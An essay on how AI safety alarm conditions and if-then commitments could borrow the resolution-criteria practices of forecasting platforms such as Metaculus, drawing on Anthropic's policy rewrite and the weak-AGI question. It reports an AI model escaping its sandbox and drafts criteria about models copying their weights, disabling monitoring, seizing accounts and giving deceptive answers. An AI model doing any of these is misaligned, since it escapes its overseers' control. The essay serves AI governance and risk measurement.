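# What AI alarm conditions can borrow from the resolution criteria of forecasting platforms

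## Alarm conditions and how a forecasting question is settled

An alarm condition is a statement, made in advance, that a specified event or finding about artificial intelligence (AI) would justify alarm or a named response. AI companies put such statements in their safety policies, and many people hold private ones. Fixing the wording early matters because, by the time something happens, the people who must respond will have money, reputations and plans that depend on whether the condition has been met.

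Forecasting platforms are websites where people assign probabilities to future events or bet money on them. Writing their questions poses much the same problem as writing AI alarm conditions, because someone has to define what will count as the event before anyone knows whether it will happen, and someone has to apply that definition afterwards. The platforms have done this thousands of times and have developed rules for it.

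An alarm condition fires when whoever is entitled to judge it finds it met. In conversation, people state conditions such as "If an AI ever acts seriously against its developers' wishes, we should stop." Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused the training of its most advanced models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment for testing). Whether that event met the condition depends almost entirely on who is reading the condition.

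A reader who would rather the alarm had not fired could interpret its condition narrowly. "Seriously" might require harm to someone outside the company, and a model that takes an unforeseen route to a goal its developers gave it is arguably not acting against their wishes. The condition's wording doesn't rule out either reading. Another reader could accept the terms but dispute the evidence, because the account comes from the developer, outsiders have not seen the logs, and a faulty sandbox may explain more than the model does. Or everyone could agree that the condition was naive and replace it with a better one, such as one that fires only if the developers cannot regain control. The new condition may well be an improvement, but replacing the old one leaves unsettled whether it was met.

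All of these are examples of reinterpretation, in which someone reads or rewrites a condition after the event in a way that changes whether it was met. The response is as vague as the trigger. Stopping could mean pausing training or ending every AI project everywhere, and "we" could mean a company or all of humanity.

Reinterpretation need not be dishonest, since the narrow reading is sometimes what the speaker meant. It can also make an alarm condition easier to meet. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a rule from 2020 under which developers would pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behavior, and argues that models have by now "done or nearly-done" everything on such a list. But "nearly-done" includes conditions that were not fully met, and a condition written after the event can be tailored to fit it.

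### If-then commitments and tripwires

AI policy has a more disciplined version of the alarm condition, called the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment, explains it to a general policy audience. If an AI model has capability X, then protective measures Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or building the model if they are not. Karnofsky calls capability X the tripwire. The idea is slightly older than the 2024 papers usually taken as its starting point. Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper, worked on the concept in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and dates the first company policies of this type to late that year.

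Karnofsky's worked example of a tripwire is a model's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may release the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model. According to the notes, the malicious person likely has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. Karnofsky does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

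Later that year Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six tripwires, including the ability to automate research on AI itself. Karnofsky thought the companies' own tripwires left a lot of room for interpretation. Google's, for instance, referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats. This matters little while models are weak, because a model that fails easy tests is far from the tripwire on almost any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, whether they have reached the tripwire depends on how it is read. Karnofsky proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval," the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model did well on that test, Karnofsky argued, one should assume a strong possibility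 that it has the dangerous ability and act accordingly.

An if-then commitment is an alarm condition that pairs a capability with a set of precautions. The term "alarm condition" also covers events, such as a sandbox escape, and statements that call for alarm without naming a response.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-documented case of what happens to these commitments under pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It rewrote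 the policy two weeks later.

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by saying that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. The company replaced much of the old policy with goals that it publishes and grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation for the end of the pause pledge. Anthropic made the change openly and, by its own account, before it reached the higher levels, so this is not strictly reinterpretation, but it does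 show that a company can withdraw a condition it set voluntarily.

The rewritten policy soon led to a dispute over evidence. One of its thresholds is met when Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, with AI's own contribution to research plausibly responsible for much of the gain. In an August report, the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2," according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, which is consistent with the company's statement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned the other way. Cotra (2026),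 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with the policy's wording and concluded that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Outsiders could not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even the evaluators, who saw the redacted evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Then on November 10 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models." So the alarm condition was triggered by a forecast that outsiders cannot check.

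New York, California and the European Union have begun to require AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an accord of voluntary safety commitments that six American companies signed on September 29, 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on training, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models cut words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Putting a number in an alarm condition therefore does not by itself prevent disputes over what the number measures.

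Other alarm conditions remain vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes safe AI is achievable. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This is also an alarm condition, but only a change of mind by the people it binds could trigger it.

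### The platforms, and the life of a question

Five platforms come up repeatedly below. Metaculus, founded by a physicist and an astrophysicist, asks its users for probabilities and scores them for accuracy. Users don't buy anything, though some tournaments pay cash prizes. Good Judgment grew out of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team won a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community in the 2010s. It runs a public forecasting site and sells forecasts made by a selected group of professionals.

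On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders use real money to buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30 percent chance. Kalshi is an exchange under US federal regulation, while Polymarket developed around cryptocurrency and settles its trades in a digital coin pegged to the dollar. Manifold is a similar market that uses play money, and almost any user can open a question on almost anything.

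Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus. The proposal must include resolution criteria, the written test that decides how the question is settled. It also includes a background text for context, which the criteria override wherever the two conflict. Volunteer moderators review the draft, typically within a week or two, and send it back if it needs work. They look for undefined terms and unhandled edge cases, and check whether the wording passes the clairvoyance test, which asks if someone who could see the future could tell from the text alone whether the event occurred. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also warns that the platform rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless the subject is important enough to justify the work.

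An accepted Metaculus question has an open date, a close date and a resolution date. Moderators can change the text until the open date. After that, Metaculus strongly discourages changes, because people have begun forecasting based on the existing wording. Nobody can update a forecast after the close date. The resolution date is when the outcome should be known, and it is often a guess.

Staff administrators then resolve the question, meaning they declare its official outcome. They are the resolver, the party with authority to do so, and they rely on the resolution source, the publication or dataset that the criteria name as evidence. One Metaculus question asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5 percent through November 2021. The rate fell below that level, so the question resolved No. If the facts stay unclear, or the wording failed to cover what happened, the administrators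 can resolve a question as ambiguous or annul it, and nobody receives a score.

Questions on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket go through a similar process, except that people trade against one another while a question is open and its resolution determines who gets paid. The two markets also decide themselves which questions to list, while Metaculus takes many of its questions from users.

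### What a second reading costs

Platforms word their resolution criteria carefully largely because ambiguity can make someone lose points or money. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's baseline score is 100 × log₂(2*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50 percent earns zero. Someone who forecasts 80 percent throughout earns about 68 points if the question resolves Yes and loses about 132 if it resolves No. A forecaster who correctly expected the event could therefore score 200 points lower because an administrator read one clause of the criteria differently. On Kalshi or Polymarket, the same person might have paid 80 cents for a contract now worth nothing.

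Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract because they set the terms on which forecasters agree to be scored. It also points out that when careful readers understand a question differently, the combined forecast mixes answers to two questions, and nobody can tell what the resulting percentage refers to.

These losses give forecasters a reason to look for flaws in the resolution criteria. A trader on the other side of a contract will quickly notice a loose definition and may profit from it. Metaculus users can flag an unclear clause to the staff. Metaculus requires stronger evidence for a complaint if nobody raised the problem before the question closed, so users benefit from reading the criteria early.

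Nobody loses in that way when an alarm condition is vague. Whoever writes it gets credit for making a commitment on the day of publication and can use the vagueness to maneuver later. The people who relied on the condition are the ones harmed. That harm could be far larger than anything a forecaster risks, but no one measures it or holds the writer responsible for it. Some pressures discourage vagueness. Anthropic, for example, has a policy that lets employees report suspected breaches of its safety rules, and a company that abandons a public promise can expect bad press. But these pressures mostly act after the event, when people are already arguing about the wording, whereas a vague forecasting question has critics from the day it opens because some of them stand to lose by it.

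## Writing a condition that an outside reader could check

The clairvoyance test, which Metaculus credits to Philip Tetlock, involves imagining someone who already knows every fact. If that person would still hesitate over the outcome, the condition's wording is unclear. A condition that passes may still be impossible for an outside reader to check, because the reader, unlike the clairvoyant, cannot see inside a company's servers.

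Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that struggle to pass the clairvoyance test. It objects that nobody can say how to tell one type of AI goal from another, or how to define one at all. A clairvoyant with full access to the logs of the August 2026 sandbox escape at OpenAI could list every command the model ran, but couldn't say whether leaving the sandbox was a goal or only a step toward the task its developers had set. If a goal is anything a system steadily steers toward, a chess program that learns to hoard pawns has one. If a goal is something stored inside the network, the clairvoyant also needs a theory of what it would look like there.

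"Not supplied" is no easier to judge, because a model that picks up a dislike of being switched off from science fiction got it from text that its developers chose for training. "Human creators" doesn't specify how to treat training data written by another AI, and "an AI" would include a student's homework project. The question also has no end date, so it could resolve Yes but never No.

Metaculus recommends replacing such a question with several narrow ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?" it suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200 percent of GDP. Metaculus does not write a set for the AI example. One might look like this:

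- Before January 1, 2028, will an AI company report that one of its models copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a computer outside the company's control, without any person telling it to?
- Before January 1, 2028, will a published evaluation find that a model disabled or altered the software monitoring it in at least 1 percent of 1,000 or more test runs, with prompts that did not suggest doing so?
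- Before January 1, 2028, will a published evaluation find that a model spent money or computing time on the same unrequested end in at least three unrelated tasks?
- Before January 1, 2028, will an AI company withdraw a publicly available model for at least seven consecutive days after reporting that it acted outside its permissions?

None of these drafts contains the word "goal." The third is closest to the original worry but is also the weakest, because "the same unrequested end" raises some of the same problems as "goal." A resolver could at least list what the model spent its money on and compare the lists. "Suggest" and "unrelated" still need definitions.

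### Drafting rules that limit later rereading

Besides its writing guide, Metaculus publishes a checklist for the moderators who approve questions. Most of its rules exist to help forecasters, but several would also make an alarm condition harder to reinterpret.

Writers should define their terms, even if the definitions seem pedantic, because the answer to a question like "will X occur?" often depends on what X means. The easiest way to reinterpret an alarm condition is to give an ordinary word a narrower meaning than readers had assumed, and a published definition prevents this. Metaculus also recommends giving examples of what the resolver should and shouldn't do. For the monitoring question above, the text could specify that a prompt telling the model to finish "at any cost" counts as suggesting interference, while a prompt that merely mentions the monitor does not. Anyone who later wants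 to exclude a similar case then has to explain how it differs from the example.

Metaculus tells its moderators to look for a full calendar date and to reject phrases such as "in this century" or deadlines counted from the day a question opened. Many questions stay open for years, and a reader a decade later may not know when the question opened. An AI policy that promises a review "within two model generations" has a worse version of this problem, because the company decides what counts as a generation. Metaculus also asks for units and time zones, and generally prefers that sums of money ten or more years ahead be adjusted for inflation.

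The rule on edge cases takes the most imagination. Writers should look for plausible situations in which the criteria don't cleanly apply, and say in the text how the question would then resolve. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for technical forecasting questions, gives several examples of the problem. One sample question resolves Yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. The criteria don't cover an article that finds the software better in a few domains and worse in most. Other edge cases satisfy the wording of a question but not its intent. A question about loss of life in the South China Sea, adapted from one that Tetlock's team actually used, could resolve Yes if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" could resolve Yes if the US government took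 over Ford for its car factories, since Ford had a self-driving research division. If an AI alarm went off over something like the Ford case, its opponents would have a good reason to ignore the next alarm.

The headline should match the criteria beneath it. Metaculus admits that this is more an art than a science, and advises cutting any complicating detail that doesn't make the question more insightful. It says a closer match produces better forecasts. The match also matters for alarm conditions because newspapers and employees will remember the headline, so a company with a bold headline and weak criteria gets credit for the headline and can still use the criteria to defend itself. Metaculus does let writers move tedious detail into the fine print, which is where such mismatches are likely to start.

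Metaculus's checklist forbids criteria that depend on another Metaculus question. Metaculus thinks a link hides complexity and prefers copying the full text, because people then reread it and may notice ambiguities. AI safety policies often define a term by referring to another document. If the company can edit that document, it can change the condition without editing the condition's own text. The checklist also covers fallback sources and questions that depend on someone's choice of words, which both matter a great deal when most of the evidence comes from the developer.

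### Good Judgment's questions and the Carlsmith exercise

Good Judgment's approach grew out of dissatisfaction with vague predictions. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10 percent or as high as 90. Forecasters whose predictions fail also have two standard defenses, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. The LessWrong post that counts AI behaviors as "done or nearly-done" uses the first defense to argue that an alarm should have fired, rather than to excuse a failed prediction.

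The tournament that Tetlock's team entered in 2011 left little room for such defenses. It was sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. In the first two years, five research programs competed on more than 200 questions about subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Each forecast's score was the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The intelligence community chose the questions, not the forecasters whose reputations were at stake. AI companies, by contrast, usually write the alarm conditions that will later bind them.

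IARPA's method of choosing questions does not carry over completely to alarm conditions. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the organizers picked questions for which a reasonable forecast would fall between 10 and 90 percent. That is sensible for comparing forecasters, who all look alike on near-certainties, but an alarm condition may be worth writing for an event with a 1 percent chance.

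People can misread even a well-worded condition. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled a question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views took it to mean "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The best forecasters considered other ways polonium could have got there and gave higher probabilities. The teams did find it. People could easily make the same mistake with an alarm condition about self-copying models, and answer whether AI is about to take over instead of whether a file moved.

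Tetlock's project grouped the top 2 percent of its forecasters each year into teams of "superforecasters," and Good Judgment later asked superforecasters a question about AI that was much harder to define. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued, in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that AI systems seeking power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. It concerns "APS" systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Roughly, they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or persuasion, and they make and carry out plans based on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve.

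Good Judgment collected probabilities and written reviews from 21 superforecasters in September 2022. It then let them argue as a team, brought in others, and took final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith compared the medians with his own estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise (by 2070, given the earlier premises) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
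|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This scales until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
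| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The definitions caused trouble. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged them for the public spreadsheet. For another superforecaster, he replaced several entries of 0.01 percent with answers such as "No answer" and "Less than .5%," which he thought fitted the written review better. The group separately gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40 percent chance of existing by 2070, half the chance it gave advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) systems. The two terms have different definitions, so the answers are compatible, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap. Most readers of an alarm condition would probably treat the two terms as near-synonyms.

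The sixth premise fails the clairvoyance test. A clairvoyant could watch humanity lose all its power and still not know whether to call that an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith himself regards the premise as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. Individual answers to it ranged from 0.1 percent to 100 percent in the first round. Answers to the first premise also ranged widely, from 5 percent to about 92 percent, but that spread can come from honest disagreement about the pace of technology. Without precise terms, nobody can tell whether people disagree about what will happen or about what the words mean, and a company that says its experts disagree about whether a threshold is near may be describing either.

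### Ambiguous questions and misaligned ones

Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* separates two failures that are easy to confuse. An ambiguous question leaves it unclear which outcomes would count, while a misaligned question may be clear but ask about something other than what the person who posed it cares about. Gil adds a third type, the uncompelling question, which fails to attract forecasters. This type matters less for alarm conditions, although a condition that no outsider bothers to check has a similar weakness.

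Gil's example of ambiguity is a bet made in 2016 between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris. The proposition was that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product, meaning meat or similar food grown from cells, for less than $100. Near the deadline it was unclear who had won, even though the proposition includes a date, a price and a physical object and looks much more precise than most statements about AI. "Regularly" might describe the last weeks of 2021 or any stretch before then. A possible test case was the test kitchen of the company SuperMeat, which initially gave its cultured meat away, but it was unclear whether the kitchen was a restaurant and whether giving food away counts as selling. The bettors needed an arbiter, who had to define the terms more precisely before applying them and was still not certain that the decision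 was right.

Nothing in the story suggests bad faith. Five years of change produced a kind of establishment that neither side had pictured in 2016, and Gil notes that ambiguity gets harder to avoid as the time horizon grows. Shlegeris and Dickens both wanted the bet settled, whereas a company deciding whether to pause a profitable model has much less reason to look for an arbiter.

As an example of misalignment, Gil cites a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea launched one, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the answer was No. Tight wording makes it harder for a resolver to bend a condition, but also harder to correct the result when the text doesn't match the intention. Gil therefore thinks some ambiguity can be useful if a trusted arbiter can follow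 the spirit of the question. Ambiguity would also help a resolver with an interest in the outcome, so an alarm condition that its own author will judge should probably lean toward tight wording.

### How often machine-written questions hold up

Writing careful criteria used to take a good deal of skilled labor. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at the company FutureSearch gave the job to AI agents that could search the web. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other agents then checked each draft separately for overall quality, for ambiguity, and for whether a machine could resolve it. Keeping only the drafts with the top mark on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine.

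To measure quality, an experienced forecaster resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and judged that three deserved annulment. With the usual small-sample correction, (3 + 1) / (100 + 2), the researchers estimated an underlying annulment rate of 3.9 percent, compared with a historical rate of about 8 percent at Metaculus. By that estimate, about 96 percent of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous. All three failures were due to unavailable data. A US government shutdown had stopped the data for one question from being collected, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the figure.

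The machine's apparent advantage over Metaculus is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the machine's rate runs from 1.1 to 8.4 percent, which includes Metaculus's figure. The questions covered less than three months at the end of 2025, which left little time for unexpected events, and AI was not one of their main topics. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects to judging the forecasting skill of people and machines on different sets of questions, and the objection applies equally to question writing.

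Annulment also misses flaws that never affect a resolution, so a question with a hopeless definition can still count as unambiguous. When Bosse and colleagues asked expert forecasters to rate 149 questions on the text alone, the experts accepted about three quarters, called 17 percent trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8 percent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. These ratings are more relevant to alarm conditions than the annulment rate, because the wording of an alarm condition matters most in unlikely circumstances.

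Even so, an automatic check for ambiguity is now cheap enough that anyone publishing an alarm condition could run one first. It would help with a weakness the researchers noticed. Questions are among the hardest to resolve when someone has to establish that an obscure event did not happen, as with the claim that no model has tampered with its monitoring.

### Whether narrow questions still catch the worry

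A skeptic could object that a condition can be easy to check and still answer the wrong question. People who worry about an AI's goals are not worried about a 1 percent rate in 1,000 test runs. The thresholds in a narrow question are all partly arbitrary, and a model could become dangerous without crossing any of them. The usual reply is that several narrow questions together cover what each one misses.

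McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing that reply in *Conditional Trees*. At the Forecasting Research Institute, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A writing team turned the vague answers into 75 forecasting questions. For each question, the writers tried several wordings and imagined how it could resolve Yes without the feared event (a false positive) or fail to resolve Yes when the event happened (a false negative). Company drafters could copy that step with almost no effort.

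Eight skilled forecasters then rated a selection of the questions by how much the answers would shift their own estimates. An event scores high only if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's estimate substantially. Questions from the interviews that resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. So narrowing a worry carefully can preserve much of what popular questions leave out.

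In absolute terms, even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove only 6.3 percent of these forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The five highest scores add up to less than 15 percent, ignoring any overlap. Extinction by 2100 is an extreme target and eight people is a tiny sample, but on this evidence a set of narrow questions leaves most of the worry uncovered.

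Some vague ideas were also hard to narrow. One expert asked whether it would become common for normally trained AI agents to take mild actions to gain power or preserve themselves, such as giving deceptive answers. This is very close to Metaculus's failing question, and the team marked it "[Not completed]," though possibly for lack of time, since it left several unused prompts unfinished. Another expert's prompt was the arrival of an APS system by 2030. The finished version resolves Yes if Joe Carlsmith says he is at least 90 percent confident that one exists, with an expert panel as a fallback. The question passes the test because a clairvoyant could listen to Carlsmith's answer, but an outside reader could not check it in any other way, and the vague part still depends on one person's judgment.

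The team's "power-seeking behavior warning shot" was more successful. The condition is met if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI after it behaves in specified ways, such as hacking, spreading copies of itself or taking control of financial accounts, with a cost threshold of $5 million. It relies on what the developers do, which is easier to see than the AI's goals, but it misses any power-seeking that nobody notices, which is the case people fear most.

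That question was one of only three, out of 13 compared, that ranked in the top half for both the skeptical forecasters and a group of worried experts. The experts' top choice, on whether an aligned AGI would exist by 2070, scored 14.7 percent with them and 0.4 percent with the skeptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also found that the two camps mostly considered different questions informative. The worried side was interested in alignment research, and the skeptics in lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. If only one camp writes the alarm conditions, they may therefore be met without persuading the other camp, whose members can truthfully say that the conditions never tested what they doubted.

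A set of questions also needs a rule for combining the answers. McCaslin and colleagues wrote such rules into individual questions. Their question on AI shutting people out of public life resolves Yes if any one of five things happens, such as AI systems freezing the assets of 1 percent of a country's population for a year. Their question on AI helping to build AI requires two out of three. If a company publishes four narrow conditions without such a rule and two of them are met, it can still argue that the other two were the ones that mattered.

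## When the chosen tests stop being run: Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

A condition built from several tests also depends on someone running them. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) opened on Metaculus on January 18, 2020 and can stay open until 2200. About 1,700 users had forecast a date by October 2025.

"Weakly general" could mean almost anything, so the author replaced it with four tests that a typical college-educated person should find easy. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text. The system must be able to:

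- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with people and programs and try to tell them apart, "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize," a medal offered by an annual chatbot contest;
- score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande dataset. These are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
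- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the US college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

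One unified system has to do all of this. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game. The rule excludes a bundle of specialized programs behind a single interface.

The question can be resolved by a direct demonstration or by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system could pass. If people contest the result, the author and two AI experts of his choosing settle it by majority vote. The official date is the day when the system and its capabilities first became public, so if someone proved in 2029 that a 2026 model qualified, the question would resolve with a 2026 date. Backdating is fair to forecasters, who can be scored later, but it is much less useful in an alarm condition, because people can't respond until they know the condition was met.

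The question is carefully drafted by the standards of Metaculus's own writing guide, with numbers, examples and a procedure for disputes. But it doesn't make anyone responsible for running the tests.

### What became of the four tests

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that AI had met three of the four criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

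The tally is a fair rough guide to what AI can do, if anything too cautious. But it misapplies the criteria by crediting three different models when the question requires a single one. A later OpenAI model could presumably do whatever an earlier one did, but that is only an inference. Each of the three results also departs from the stated test.

Nobody can win the Loebner silver medal any more, because the contest has lapsed. A companion question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), drew five forecasters, with a median answer of July 2031. They put only 0.5 percent on a date after 2100, the closest option to "never." The question closed in March 2025 and resolved as ambiguous. The weakly general question can still be resolved without the contest because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but someone has to decide what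 type that is. Metaculus administrators noticed that past judges had tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas, and took the clause to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

That reading makes the test harder in a way that has little to do with intelligence. An informed judge could expose most commercial chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because they would respond with a lecture on why they can't help. To pass, a developer would have to build a version that hides what it is, which customers aren't asking for.

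The Winograd result is weaker than Mollick's tally suggests. OpenAI reported 77.7 percent for GPT-3 on Winogrande in 2020 and 87.5 percent for GPT-4 in 2023, both below the required 90. GPT-3 came close to 90 on the older and smaller Winograd set, but the question requires a robust version. Today's models would very probably pass, but their developers have mostly moved on to harder tests, so a published score for the newest model may not exist.

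GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the SAT in 2023, well above the 75th percentile the question requires. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is harder to check, because old exams are all over the internet, developers rarely publish what they trained on, and a developer may not know how many exams were included. The SAT moved from paper to screens in 2024, so the only exams that fit the question are old ones that have been available as training data for years. People also misstate the criterion when they repeat it. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) gives it as approximately 75 percent accuracy rather than the 75th percentile.

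*Montezuma's Revenge* was a sensible choice in 2020. The player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score has almost nothing to learn from at first. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked for the best result by February 2023 from a program without built-in knowledge of the game. The median forecast was about 1.08 million points, but the question resolved at 43,791. The game may have been harder than forecasters thought, or researchers may have lost interest in it, and the score doesn't show which. The score also doesn't settle the weakly general AI question, which counts rooms and hours rather than points.

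Some evidence suggests that forecasters did not see the game as the main obstacle. In November 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes of learning, was April 29, 2026. The median for the weakly general question, which allows 100 hours, was about a year and a half later. Only 62 people had answered the narrower question, so the gap may just reflect a different crowd. It would also make sense if forecasters expected AI to master the game well before anyone put one system through all four tests. Manifold traders have made the same point about a market on whether an AI will finish the game Minecraft in under ten minutes, with one commenting that it came down to whether anyone would try.

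Some observers now read the question loosely. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes it as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 because of GPT-3 and Agent57, a program that plays Atari games. Those are again two systems, and neither could do the other's tasks. A tester of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, went further and built a simpler platform game, adjusted so that Operator could make out the objects in it. The tester was impressed by how the agent corrected its mistakes and concluded that it now met the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion as originally intended, while accepting that the real game's visuals and controls were far beyond it. This reading makes the test easier. It may match what the question's author wanted in 2020, but a skeptic has no reason to accept it.

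### What the forecasts were measuring

The table lists median forecasts recorded on Metaculus, on the Longterm Wiki, and in a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The second column shows forecasts for a stricter question about "general AI," whose criteria are given below.

| When recorded | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
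| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between the first two rows, the weakly general median was much earlier. It was October 18, 2025 when someone opened a Manifold market on the subject. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT45 AI News List* (2026), Mollick said that forecasters now expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. On these figures, the dates forecast in early 2026 were about the same as those forecast in October 2022, or slightly later, and by the middle of 2026 they were earlier again.

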